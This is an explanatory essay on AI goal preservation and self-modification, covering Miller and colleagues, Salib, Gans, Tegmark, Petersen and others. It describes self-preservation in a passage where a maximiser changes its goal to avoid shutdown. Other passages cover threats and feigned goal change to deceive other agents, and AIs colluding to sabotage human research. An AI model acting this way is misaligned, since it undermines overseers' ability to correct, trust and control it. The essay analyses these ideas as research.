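The machine can gain even more with a threat. Suppose it can do $15 of damage to Alice's property, but would lose 20 paperclips by doing so. With its original goal, it would not punish her for refusing to lend the press, because the punishment would come too late to change her decision. But if it changes its goal so that failing to carry out a threat is as bad as losing 50 paperclips, it will punish her if she refuses. She would rather lose $10 than $15, so she lends the press. The machine gets all 100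 paperclips and never has to carry out the threat. It gains more by becoming vindictive than by becoming honest, so there is no reason to expect these changes to make machines nicer.

Honesty can also be a disadvantage. In another of the paper's examples, the machine defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if unsure. Suppose the machine loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. If everyone knows that the machine cannot lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker will infer from silence that the castle is weak. The machine then loses 50 on average. If everyone knows that it can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its announcements and always raids the fields, so the machine loses 20.

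In one example, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then produce green paperclips to hurt it, which furthers its original goal of maximising the number of paperclips.

All of this depends on other agents being able to tell whether the change is real. In the promise game, a machine that only pretended to have changed would make 100 paperclips if Alice believed it and none if she caught it. Pretending makes more paperclips on average than really changing whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30 per cent. Miller and colleagues accept that the machine would do better by pretending successfully than by really changing. Other agents will therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake, and will also worry that the machine has hidden a program that will later restore its old goal.

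### From one ruler to a crowd

How much of its goal a machine would give up depends on who else is around. The paper considers three environments.

In the first case, the machine is by far the most powerful agent, so it needn't care what others think of it and has no strategic reason to change its goal. Most versions of the paperclip story describe this case, with one machine converting the planet into paperclips and nobody able to stop it.

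In the second case, a few other agents, who may be the machine's own programmers, are strong enough to matter. The paper opens with a paperclip maximiser of roughly human intelligence whose programmers are considering turning it off. To reassure them, the maximiser gives their desires the same weight as paperclips. It later gives a third of the weight to humanity as a whole, so that people whose desires it had left out have less reason to fear it. It expects each change to increase the number of paperclips it eventually makes.

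In the third, "hyper-competitive" environment, many machines with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive. A slight disadvantage is fatal, and the machines don't coordinate to limit the competition. Let p be the share of a machine's utility function that it devotes to influencing others, for instance by caring about not betraying its friends. If one machine has a p of 0.50 and another has a p of 0.51, potential allies will prefer the second, other things being equal. The first then has to raise its p or lose allies it can't survive without. As machines keep responding this way, p approaches 1, and the survivors care about little besides influencing others.

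Miller and colleagues suggest that such machines might end up with nearly the same utility function, whatever they started with, but they don't predict it. The machines might instead agree on a maximum for p and keep most of their original goals. There might also be no single best goal to converge on. For example, if aggressive machines do well against passive ones but badly against each other, a mixture of the two could persist.

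### Which orthogonality thesis fails?

Miller and colleagues say that their examples refute a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal *in any given environment*. On their weak version, each such pair need only be possible in *some* environment. (These versions differ from the Alignment Forum's weak and strong forms, described earlier.) The examples do not refute the weak version, since a machine without rivals can be extremely intelligent and want nothing but paperclips. The January 2020 preprint made the same distinction in its text, but its title referred to a violation of the orthogonality thesis without qualification, and "strong" was added in the published title.

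Even the strong version of the orthogonality thesis fails only if saying that high intelligence and a goal "can go together" means that they "can stay together". When the machine decides to rewrite itself, it is already highly intelligent and still wants only paperclips. The authors call the cases violations of orthogonality because the decision usually depends on how intelligent the machine is. This dependence is a reason to expect intelligence to affect which goals last, which is a question about goal preservation.

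### How often would it happen?

In the promise game, the machine gives up its goal because doing so serves that goal better than keeping it would. This is consistent with the careful form of the five-step argument for goal preservation, which says that an agent judges a change by its present goal. But it contradicts the prediction that the agent will always choose to keep that goal.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how common the exceptions are. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström believe that there are "a vast number of situations" in which a machine would gain from changing its utility function. A year later, writing alone, Häggström expected a superintelligent agent to change its final goal rarely or never, outside certain special situations in game theory. Both views could be right if the machine has no serious rivals for most of its existence. A machine that has to deal with powerful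 agents from the start, including the people who can switch it off, may face such situations all the time.

In Häggström's extreme example, a stronger machine that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps a paperclip maximiser, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the same goal. If it refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of a mountain. The paperclip maximiser calculates that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it changes its goal.

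Häggström adds that this works if the machine follows causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would cause, or evidential decision theory, which judges it by what it would be evidence for. It seems not to work under functional decision theory, a more recent and controversial approach in which an agent takes into account that others may have predicted how it makes decisions. If the kidnapper can see from the agent's code that it would refuse, there is little point in threatening it. So a machine might protect itself from some of these pressures by reasoning differently, without changing its goal.

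A series of goal changes is more dangerous than a single one, because each new goal becomes the standard for judging the next. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance. To make it binding, both adopt a goal that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful third machine whose goal is more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt that goal.

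Suppose war would leave them with 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks, and giving in would mean no paperclips and 200 thumbtacks. War scores 40 on their shared goal and giving in scores 100, so they give in. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It approved each change by the goal it had at the time, but war would have scored higher on its original goal, with 40 paperclips instead of none.

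The paper's remedy is that when the machine first changes its goal, it adds a clause forbidding any later change that would be worse by its original goal. With this clause, it would have refused the third machine's demand. But its partner also has to trust it. A thumbtack maximiser has little reason to ally with a machine that could easily stop valuing thumbtacks, so the more freedom the machine keeps to return to its old goal, the less it gains from the alliance.

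## Can an agent be sure that a smarter successor shares its goal?

A machine with good reason to keep its goal may still fail to preserve it, because the successor it builds has a different one. If the factory computer could predict everything its successor would do, it could check each action in advance, but it would then have little need for the successor, so it has to rely on a machine whose plans it can't foresee.

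In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the requirement that an agent be able to approve a successor by reasoning about how the successor makes decisions, without knowing what those decisions will be. They called this the Vingean principle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines a property of an agent as one that "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it. The property then repeats from one version to the next, as a tile repeats across a floor.

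### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered agents that act only on proofs. Suppose the factory computer carries out a plan only if it can prove, in a formal proof system called T, that the plan is safe for paperclip production. It designs a faster computer that follows the same rule, also using T. The new computer seems trustworthy, since it too will do only what T proves to be safe.

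To approve the new computer, however, the old one must prove in T that the new one's plans will be safe. The old computer knows that the new one will act on a plan only after T has proved the plan safe. To conclude from this that the plans are safe, it needs a further premise for every possible plan: if T proves the plan safe, then the plan is safe.

T can't supply all of these statements, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □φ stand for "T proves φ", and let ⊢ stand for "proves". For any T that can handle basic arithmetic:

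If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

In words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can also prove φ itself.

Suppose melting down the presses would ruin the factory. If T proves only true statements, it can't prove that melting them down is safe. By Löb's theorem, T also can't prove "if T proves that melting down the presses is safe, then melting them down is safe". So the old computer can't rule out that the new one will find a proof that this is safe and melt them down. People who trust T can see that no such proof exists, but the old computer can't, because it has only T to reason with.

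The theorem takes four steps to prove:

1. Construct a statement ψ that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Gödel's methods make this possible.
2. If T proves ψ, it also proves "if T proves ψ, then φ". It can confirm that it has proved ψ, so it proves φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, which gives T ⊢ (□ψ → □φ).
3. Now assume that T ⊢ (□φ → φ). Together with step 2, this gives T ⊢ (□ψ → φ).
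4. The last statement is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ. T can confirm that it has done so, and by step 3 it therefore proves φ.

The old computer can get round the obstacle by using a stronger system than its successor. If it uses T plus an axiom stating that whatever T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses T. But that successor can approve only a machine with a still weaker system. A computer with ten such axioms, each stating that whatever can be proved from T and the earlier axioms is true, could approve a line of ten successors. Each would be able to prove less than the one before, even though it was meant to be an improvement.

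The old computer could also check each of its successor's proofs before letting it act, since checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. The old computer would then have to stay in charge of every decision.

A more promising approach is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent might be very confident in its successor without proving anything about it. But he didn't show that such an agent would trust its successor.

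Demski and colleagues sketch proofs that some agents would trust a smarter successor. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. In one version, the agent starts by choosing its response to every possible observation. It has no reason to modify itself later, but this isn't really trust, because it has no decisions left to make.

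In a more realistic version, the agent makes one decision at a time, knowing only that its later decisions will follow the same rule. Demski and colleagues show that it still won't strictly prefer to modify itself, but they need strong assumptions. Each modification can change only one later decision. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will be, which they compare to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you have found it. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of anonymous notes on the theorem, an error in this estimate weakens the guarantee by the same amount.

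Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, helps an agent reason about itself by letting it be uncertain about the results of its own calculations. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises them so that a bookmaker with limited computing power can't easily exploit it. But its early probabilities can be almost anything, which is a problem for a decision theory that relies on what the agent would have wanted at the start. Demski and colleagues list extra conditions that they conjecture would solve this problem, but they have not yet proved it.

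The Löbian obstacle is therefore a problem for an agent that insists on proof. An agent willing to accept some risk can build the successor anyway, but it has to decide how much risk is worth taking.

### Would a paperclip maximiser refuse to improve itself?

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2017) argues that a paperclip maximiser might find it too risky to create a successor. His model is a "jungle" economy, in which any agent can take everything from a weaker one at no loss to itself. The maximiser starts with no power. If it could use resources to increase its own power directly, and each increase brought in more resources than it used, it would continue until it owned everything, as in the usual paperclip story.

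Gans also assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals. To gain power, the maximiser needs to switch on an AI whose goal is to gain power. That AI would become stronger than the maximiser and use every available resource, including the paperclip factory, to become stronger still. The maximiser therefore leaves it switched off, because it can then make some paperclips and would otherwise end up with none.

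The maximiser would still switch on an AI to research better ways of making paperclips, since that AI would have no power to seize the factory. But the maximiser would have to trade with people for its wire, and they would be no worse off for its existence. In a VoxEU column on the same argument, *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans concludes that the greater danger is a person who gives an AI the goal of acquiring power.

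The maximiser could try giving the power-seeking AI the goal of handing over whatever it acquires. Gans replies that the AI could never be certain it had enough power, so it might keep spending resources to get more. But he leaves open whether a machine that improves itself directly could commit its later self to its original goal. If it could, the usual story would apply again.

A forum discussion of the column, also called *AI and the paperclip problem*, raises another objection: the maximiser doesn't have to be sure that its successor will want paperclips. Suppose it can make a million (10⁶) paperclips as it is, while a much more capable successor with the same goal could make 10²⁰. If p is the probability that the successor shares its goal, building the successor is better whenever:

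p × 10²⁰ > 10⁶

So the maximiser should take the gamble if p is greater than one in 100 trillion. This assumes that utility rises in proportion to the number of paperclips. If extra paperclips were worth nothing beyond the first two million, the maximiser should take the gamble only if the successor is more likely than not to share its goal.

The same calculation gives the maximiser a reason to wait. If it could raise p from 50 to 51 per cent by studying the problem for longer, it would gain 10¹⁸ expected paperclips, a trillion times what it can make on its own. A maximiser with no rivals and plenty of time would therefore postpone building its successor rather than abandon the plan.

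### Salib's case for a pause

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2024) reaches a conclusion similar to Gans's without assuming that an AI must improve by building specialists. Salib argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that it threatens people.

An agent can't be sure that a successor trained with the same reward will share its goal, because the successor may learn a different goal from that reward. Suppose a machine that was rewarded for making paperclips has come to value bending metal into the right shape. It trains a successor with the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster. If the successor comes to value casting for its own sake, the designers may be pleased with the extra paperclips, but the first machine has created a rival for its metal. To avoid this, the first machine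 would have to find its own goal among billions of numerical parameters and transfer it to the successor. That is much harder than copying a reward function, and people don't know how to do it either.

Whether a machine sees this danger in time depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning a successor with its own goal.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What Salib expects |
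|---|---|
| Improving, recognising the risk, aligning | It improves until it recognises the risk, then pauses |
| Improving, aligning, recognising the risk | It improves without a pause |
| Recognising the risk, improving, aligning | It waits until it can align a successor |
| Recognising the risk, aligning, improving | It waits until it has both of the other abilities |
| Aligning before the other two | It improves as soon as it can |

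Salib thinks the third row is by far the most likely. Anyone who can improve an AI must understand that it has goals and that a better version might pursue them in unexpected ways, which is most of what they need to recognise the risk. Aligning an improved AI seems harder than building one, because most ways of building one would leave it misaligned. Salib therefore predicts that, if AIs have any influence over progress, it will level off for a time at roughly human-level ability.

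Salib argues that if alignment is easier than self-improvement, that would also be good news, since people can already improve AI and should soon be able to align it. But his argument depends on alignment being equally hard for people and AI. A machine whose goal is written in a readable form might be able to pass it on easily, while its designers still struggle to write down what they want.

### Copies, rivals and unseen dangers

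A machine can also become more capable without building a successor whose goal it can't be sure of. It could run on faster processors, or make exact copies of itself, which would start with the same goal. If the goal is for there to be more paperclips, no matter who makes them, each copy would help achieve it.

Salib replies that the copies may be competitors. Training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself, so it may come to want paperclips that *it* has made, and two copies with this self-referential goal would compete for the same wire. This is possible but not inevitable, because a machine that wants more paperclips in the world would usually earn the same reward as one that wants to make more itself. The reward alone therefore doesn't determine which one training will produce. The machine could also delete each copy after a short task, before their goals had time to diverge.

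Salib accepts that better hardware is a fairly low-risk improvement, though a large increase in speed might change a machine's priorities, and a chip factory would be hard to hide from people. Still, a machine could use these safer improvements to get better at aligning a more ambitious successor.

Rivals may limit the time a machine has to make sure its successor shares its goal. Suppose a successor built today has a 50 per cent chance of sharing the goal, and another year's work would raise this to 90 per cent. If a rival has a 60 per cent chance of taking over during that year, waiting has only a 36 per cent chance of success (0.4 × 0.9), so the machine should build now. If the rival's chance is 20 per cent, waiting has a 72 per cent chance of success, so the machine should wait. The rival could be the machine's own developers, who will probably stop running it once they have something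 better. Refusing to build a successor won't preserve the machine's goal if people then build one with a different goal.

Salib suggests that AIs could resist this pressure together. They might be able to read each other's code, or predict what an exact copy would do, and at first there might be only a few of them. They might even sabotage human research to stop people from building something more capable. Their situation could resemble a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best to cooperate as long as the others do. But as people built more AIs, cooperation would become harder to maintain.

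A machine may also miss the danger in a particular change, even if it can explain why a successor might have different goals. Salib noted in 2024 that GPT-4 could readily give that explanation. It is much harder to notice that one of ten thousand small edits has made paperclips slightly less important to the successor.

### Small errors over many upgrades

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined how much harm such small mistakes could do. They started from the model of Everitt and colleagues, in which a perfect optimiser that judges by its present goal never adopts a policy that serves that goal less well. They then made the agent imperfect in four ways:

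- It makes choices that are slightly worse than the best available.
- Its utility function is slightly wrong.
- Its beliefs about the world are slightly wrong.
- It discounts the future too heavily.

Errors in knowledge (the last three) cause the agent some loss, but the possible loss doesn't grow as the agent modifies itself, whereas the loss from errors in choosing can grow exponentially.

As before, γ is the discount factor. Let ε be the most that the agent's initial choice can fall short of the best one, in total discounted value. After it has had t steps in which to modify itself, the most it can expect to lose from then on is:

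min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ) )

With γ at 0.9, a perfect future is worth 10. If ε is 0.01, the limit grows like this:

| Step | Largest expected loss from then on | The same loss as valued at step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 45 | 1.03 | 0.01 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) | just under 0.01 |

This happens because, as the last column shows, the agent at the start gives so little weight to step 67 that losing everything from that point on looks like a tiny mistake. It may therefore adopt a later policy that is useless by its original goal. By the time the loss is large, the new policy is choosing the actions, and nothing in the model makes the agent change back.

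Choosing ten times more accurately, so that ε is 0.001, delays the worst case by only about 22 steps. Caring more about the future delays it for longer. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.01, it takes more than 900 steps to reach the point where the agent could lose everything.

By contrast, suppose an agent chooses perfectly but has a utility function that is wrong by up to 0.01 at each moment. With γ at 0.9, it can lose at most 0.2 out of 10, as measured by the correct function, however many times it modifies itself. It pursues a slightly wrong goal well and rejects any change that would serve that goal less well. If its beliefs are wrong instead, with probabilities off by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose about 1.65. That loss is much larger than 0.01, but it doesn't grow over time.

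These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. Their agent can rewrite itself in any way at every step, and no human corrects it. They also leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself. The agent has lost no more than 0.01 by its own discounted measure. The decay matters to people who care about the distant future for its own sake and gave the agent a discount factor only to make its calculations manageable.

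### Goertzel's metagoals

If small errors can build up, a designer might want a way to bring the machine back towards a stable goal after each change. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes giving the machine metagoals, which are goals about how it manages its other goals. The metagoal could be to keep its main goals stable as it changes, or to let them change only gradually.

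Goertzel, an AI researcher, doubts that a designer can protect a goal by making part of the machine unchangeable. The machine could change its other parts to bypass the fixed one, or persuade someone to alter it. Using other AIs as guards helps only if they have suitable goals themselves.

The stability metagoals rely on the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be the process that turns one version of the machine into the next, and let d measure how different two versions are. F is a contraction if, for some number c below 1 and any two versions x and y:

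d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)

Repeating F then brings the machine ever closer to a fixed point, a single version that F leaves unchanged. Goertzel applies this to probability distributions over the machine's possible states, because nobody can predict exactly how it will develop.

Contraction would limit the build-up of errors. If each upgrade halved the machine's distance from the fixed point but added an error of 0.01, a machine that started at the fixed point would always stay within 0.02 of it.

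But the fixed point need not be the original goal. Suppose a machine gives weight x to paperclips and the rest to staples, and each upgrade changes x to 0.5x + 0.2. If the machine starts with paperclips as its only goal, x falls from 1 to 0.7, then 0.55, then 0.475, and approaches 0.4. The machine ends up with a stable goal that gives most of its weight to staples. To preserve the original goal, a designer would have to make it the fixed point, which requires specifying it correctly.

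For some of the gradual-change metagoals, Goertzel uses Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that a fixed point exists under certain conditions but gives no general method for finding it exactly. Gradual changes can also add up. A machine that shifted 1% of its goal's original weighting from paperclips to staples at each upgrade would have staples as its only goal after 100 upgrades. Goertzel suggests a hybrid in which the machine lets its goals evolve when it can do so safely and otherwise holds them steady. His proofs are only sketches, and he doesn't expect the approach to provide absolute guarantees.

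### Can AI systems align other AI systems?

Some AI systems already modify themselves in a limited way. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues discuss experiments in which coding agents edit their own code and a search procedure favours the versions that score best on programming tests. They found that a version's score doesn't reliably predict how much further improvement it can lead to. So even a successor's abilities can be hard to judge from its parent's test results, and its goals are harder to test than its programming ability. These agents don't pause as Salib predicts, but they are a poor test of his argument because the search procedure chooses which versions to develop.

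*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, provides more direct evidence from AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. This weakens Salib's claim that aligning an AI is about as hard for another AI as it is for people, at least when success can be measured reliably. But a machine building its successor would have to align something more capable than itself, and might have no test for the failure that matters most.

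It would also have to choose a method before seeing the results, and AI systems are much weaker at that kind of judgement. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans and 50 per cent for guessing.

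## Does learning more about the world change what the goal means?

Even if an agent keeps its utility function unchanged, learning more about the world can change what the function refers to. The agent applies the function to outcomes described in terms of its current model of the world. If it replaces that model with a better one, the function may no longer apply to anything the agent believes exists.

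De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, used the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent replaces the model of the world in which its goal is defined. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If it then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in its basic description of the world at all. The agent has to work out what its goal requires in the new terms before it can make any plans.

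An agent could avoid the problem by having a goal about its own sensory inputs, since the list of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent believes about their causes. For example, a factory computer could try to maximise the count on its scanner. But as de Blanc points out, people build machines to change the world, and a signal is only a proxy for the changes they want.

### Matching two models

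De Blanc's method transfers a goal from one model to another when both have a finite number of states. In each model, the agent acts, the world moves to a state the agent can't see directly, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. Both models have the same possible actions and observations, so they can be compared.

Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The method looks for a map, φ, that gives the probability that each old state is the counterpart of a given new state. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of its possible counterparts, weighted by those probabilities:

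U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U₀(r)

Here r runs over the old states, and U₀ is the original utility function.

To judge a candidate for φ, the method adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones, and uses each model to imitate the other. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The method runs the same check in the other direction, and also checks that both models lead the agent to expect similar observations. Let Tˣ be a model's table of probabilities for moving between states after action x, and let A be its table of probabilities for observations. The method chooses φ and ψ to make this total as small as possible:

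Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The sums run over the actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when they are identical.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The second column of this table gives the best map that a simple search program found in ten runs. The last column shows what the same map would do to a different goal, which is to stand on the second square from the left.

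| New square | Old counterpart | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal stays the same, because the right end of the corridor is easy to recognise in both models. The other goal changes, because it used to give the agent either a full score or none, and it now gives half the score for standing in the middle.

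De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also matches states only by how they lead to one another and to observations, so it can preserve a goal only if the goal depends on nothing else.

### From visible objects to particles

Suppose the factory computer starts with a model that contains only visible objects, each with a material, a shape and a size. Its utility function counts steel objects with the familiar double loop. The computer then adopts a model that contains only particles, and the function has nothing to count. It could translate its goal in at least two ways:

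- The shape rule counts any connected group of atoms that forms a steel double loop.
- The grip rule counts such a group only if it could hold two sheets of paper together.

Every double loop the factory has made could hold paper, and its staples and offcuts were never double loops. Both rules therefore give the same result as the old function for every object the computer has encountered. But the computer can also use the particle model to work out how to build a paperclip 20 nanometres long, from wire two or three atoms thick. The steel in one ordinary 30-millimetre clip would make about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ of these.

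| Object | Old function | Shape rule | Grip rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paperclip | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Staple | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offcut of wire | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20-nanometre clip | no entry | 1 | 0 |

Learning more about the tiny clip won't determine whether it is worth making. The computer may already have data on where every atom is and how far the wire bends, and the two rules would still give different answers. A third rule, that a paperclip must be large enough to see, fits the past cases equally well.

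De Blanc's method would probably reject the tiny clips, because a heap of them looks and behaves more like dust than like anything the old model classified as a paperclip. That may be what the designers wanted, but the method reaches this answer by measuring similarity, with no information about what paperclips are for.

Reward functions that machines learn from examples have the same weakness. *GIFT* (2026) describes a robot that learns its reward function from demonstrations with a paintbrush. The function may then give arbitrary values to situations involving modelling clay, even if the clay plays the same part in the task. The paper proposes basing the reward on what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. For the factory computer, this would favour the grip rule, if the computer could tell what its designers were trying to achieve.

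### Goals that may have no place in physics

The paperclip goal has too many possible translations into the new model, but a goal might also have none. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Tegmark (2014) imagines a machine whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark argues that any goal we state in today's terms could likewise turn out to refer to something that doesn't exist, even one as appealing as making human life more meaningful.

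On this view, a truly well-defined goal would have to specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. But time may not have a well-defined end, and an arrangement the machine achieved earlier wouldn't last. Only goals stated in purely physical quantities, such as entropy or the universe's capacity for computation, are sure to stay well defined as a machine learns more. Tegmark knows of no such goal that is also desirable. Humans are not the best solution to any well-defined problem in physics, so a machine with such a goal could probably achieve it more fully by getting rid of them.

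The standard is stricter than an optimiser needs. A paperclip maximiser could count the clips that exist at each moment and add up the counts, without choosing a final arrangement for everything. It could also give every arrangement without paperclips the same score. Some objects would be borderline paperclips, but it could still prefer a thousand ordinary clips to none. The soul example is also unusual because it involves discovering that the thing the goal refers to doesn't exist. A complete physics would explain what paperclips are made of without implying that they don't exist.

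Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, proposes for such cases that if something you value turns out to be made of something else, you should by default value what it's made of in the same way. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could decide that there is no real heat and stop caring about it, or decide that heat was always this motion and go on preferring warm summers to cold winters. Arbital recommends the second response but accepts that the first is equally consistent. An agent therefore can't choose between them on consistency alone.

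The rule is harder to apply if one thing turns out to be two. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and of fireplaces as a single quality, they would have to decide whether to keep valuing both. The rule also doesn't help the soul-saving machine, which has found nothing that souls are made of. If that machine keeps its utility function unchanged, every world without souls scores the same, so only the remote chance that souls exist can affect its choices, and it might spend all its resources on that chance.

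### Paperclips that nobody can use

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that even "maximize paperclips" leaves too many questions open for programmers to answer in advance, such as whether staples count, or whether clips in a computer simulation do. Giving the machine a sample paperclip and telling it to make more things like the sample doesn't solve the problem, because the machine still needs a way to determine which similarities matter.

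Near the end of the usual story, the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into clip-shaped objects. The most important question is whether these objects are paperclips, since there is nothing left to clip and nobody to do it. If an object must have some chance of being useful to count as a paperclip, the machine has defeated its own purpose, and a machine that understood this in advance would be much less dangerous.

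Petersen concludes that a superintelligence would have to learn its final goal. Learning requires a standard of correctness, and Petersen proposes coherence, meaning how well all the machine's beliefs and aims fit together, with none of them immune to revision. For example, a goal that both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres is incoherent, so the machine would have to revise it. Petersen offers this standard in response to the objection that a machine can't learn its final goal, because any standard it used to correct that goal would seem to be its real final goal.

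Petersen then argues that a machine planning for its successors to carry on its projects should see that it is carrying on those of its predecessors, including its designers. It will therefore try to learn what they wanted paperclips for. Since there is no sharp boundary between the designers' goals and everyone else's, it will look for a goal that fits with all of them, which Petersen considers close to ethical reasoning. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be "superethical" in this way at about 30 per cent.

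The argument's weakest step is the one from coherence to the designers' wishes. The machine can adopt the shape rule and also believe that its designers wanted useful clips without contradicting itself, because the rule is a goal and the belief is about people. Coherence would require the machine to serve its designers' purposes only if it already aimed to continue their project.

Petersen also accepts that the argument might fail for a simple goal. Programmers might be able to specify the alloy, shape and range of sizes so precisely that the machine had nothing left to learn, in which case "we would still be in serious trouble."

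Wolfhart Totschnig, in *Fully Autonomous AI*, denies that technical language can fix a goal in this way. We define technical terms by other terms, and the whole network depends on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. The definition of the metre, for instance, refers to light, a vacuum and the second. Chemists once thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. Someone who received an old instruction to produce phlogiston today would have to either take the word as the writer understood it, and conclude that the task is impossible, or ask what the writer would have meant if they had known modern chemistry. Lawyers have a similar dispute about how to read old constitutions.

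However, theories can change a great deal without much effect on a goal. Scientists redefined the metre in terms of light in 1983, and this made no noticeable difference to the measured length of a paperclip. Totschnig acknowledges that this part of the argument depends on a speculative judgement about how far a machine's understanding of its goal would shift. The shift could be large for a goal like "serve humanity" but negligible for one that describes a piece of wire in detail.

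In a commentary, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, the computer scientist Louise Dennis agrees that it is hard to imagine a superintelligent machine that can't move beyond a rigid definition of a paperclip. But Dennis doubts that this "failure of imagination" shows that no such machine could exist. Dennis also distinguishes a goal in ordinary speech, which is often abstract, from a utility function, which measures a definite quantity.

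That gap limits how far the argument from meaning applies. If a machine's utility function directly measures wire of a certain shape, the machine can learn everything about the English word "paperclip" without changing what it counts. A machine that receives its goal as an English sentence, as language-model agents do, has more to interpret.

Even a machine that took its goal to mean useful paperclips might be dangerous. Suppose each clip weighs one gram and needs two sheets of office paper, which together weigh about ten grams. The machine would get one eleventh as many clips from the same mass, but it would still have a reason to use all the mass it could find. If it counts any clip that somebody *could* use, it might need only one clerk, who could in principle use any one of them.

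Totschnig concludes that we needn't fear a paperclip maximiser but also can't hope to control a superintelligence through the goal we give it. The conclusion also relies on a separate argument that a machine could find its goal invalid. The argument about meaning supports the claim about control better than the claim that we needn't fear a paperclip maximiser, because if people can't predict how a machine will interpret its goal, they can't be sure that it will choose a harmless interpretation.

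### Finding the goal in a learned model

A designer can reduce the room for interpretation by tying the goal to a pattern that should survive changes in the machine's model. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to do this for a machine that must learn its model from experience. The designers supply specifications, such as descriptions, pictures or measurements, and the machine looks for structures in its model that match them. They might specify a person by name, address and photograph. If nothing matches, the machine either fails or keeps looking.

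This approach suits environments that designers partly understand, and Hibbard places the physical world in this category. The designers of a chess program know everything about its world, so they can write the goal directly. If designers knew nothing about an environment, they would have nothing to specify.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates two difficulties for a designer who wants a machine to make diamonds. First, the designer may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since the known particles could be made of unknown ones. Second, a designer who does know may still be unable to find diamonds in the machine's model, because the model may not label them. Better physics would help only with the first difficulty.

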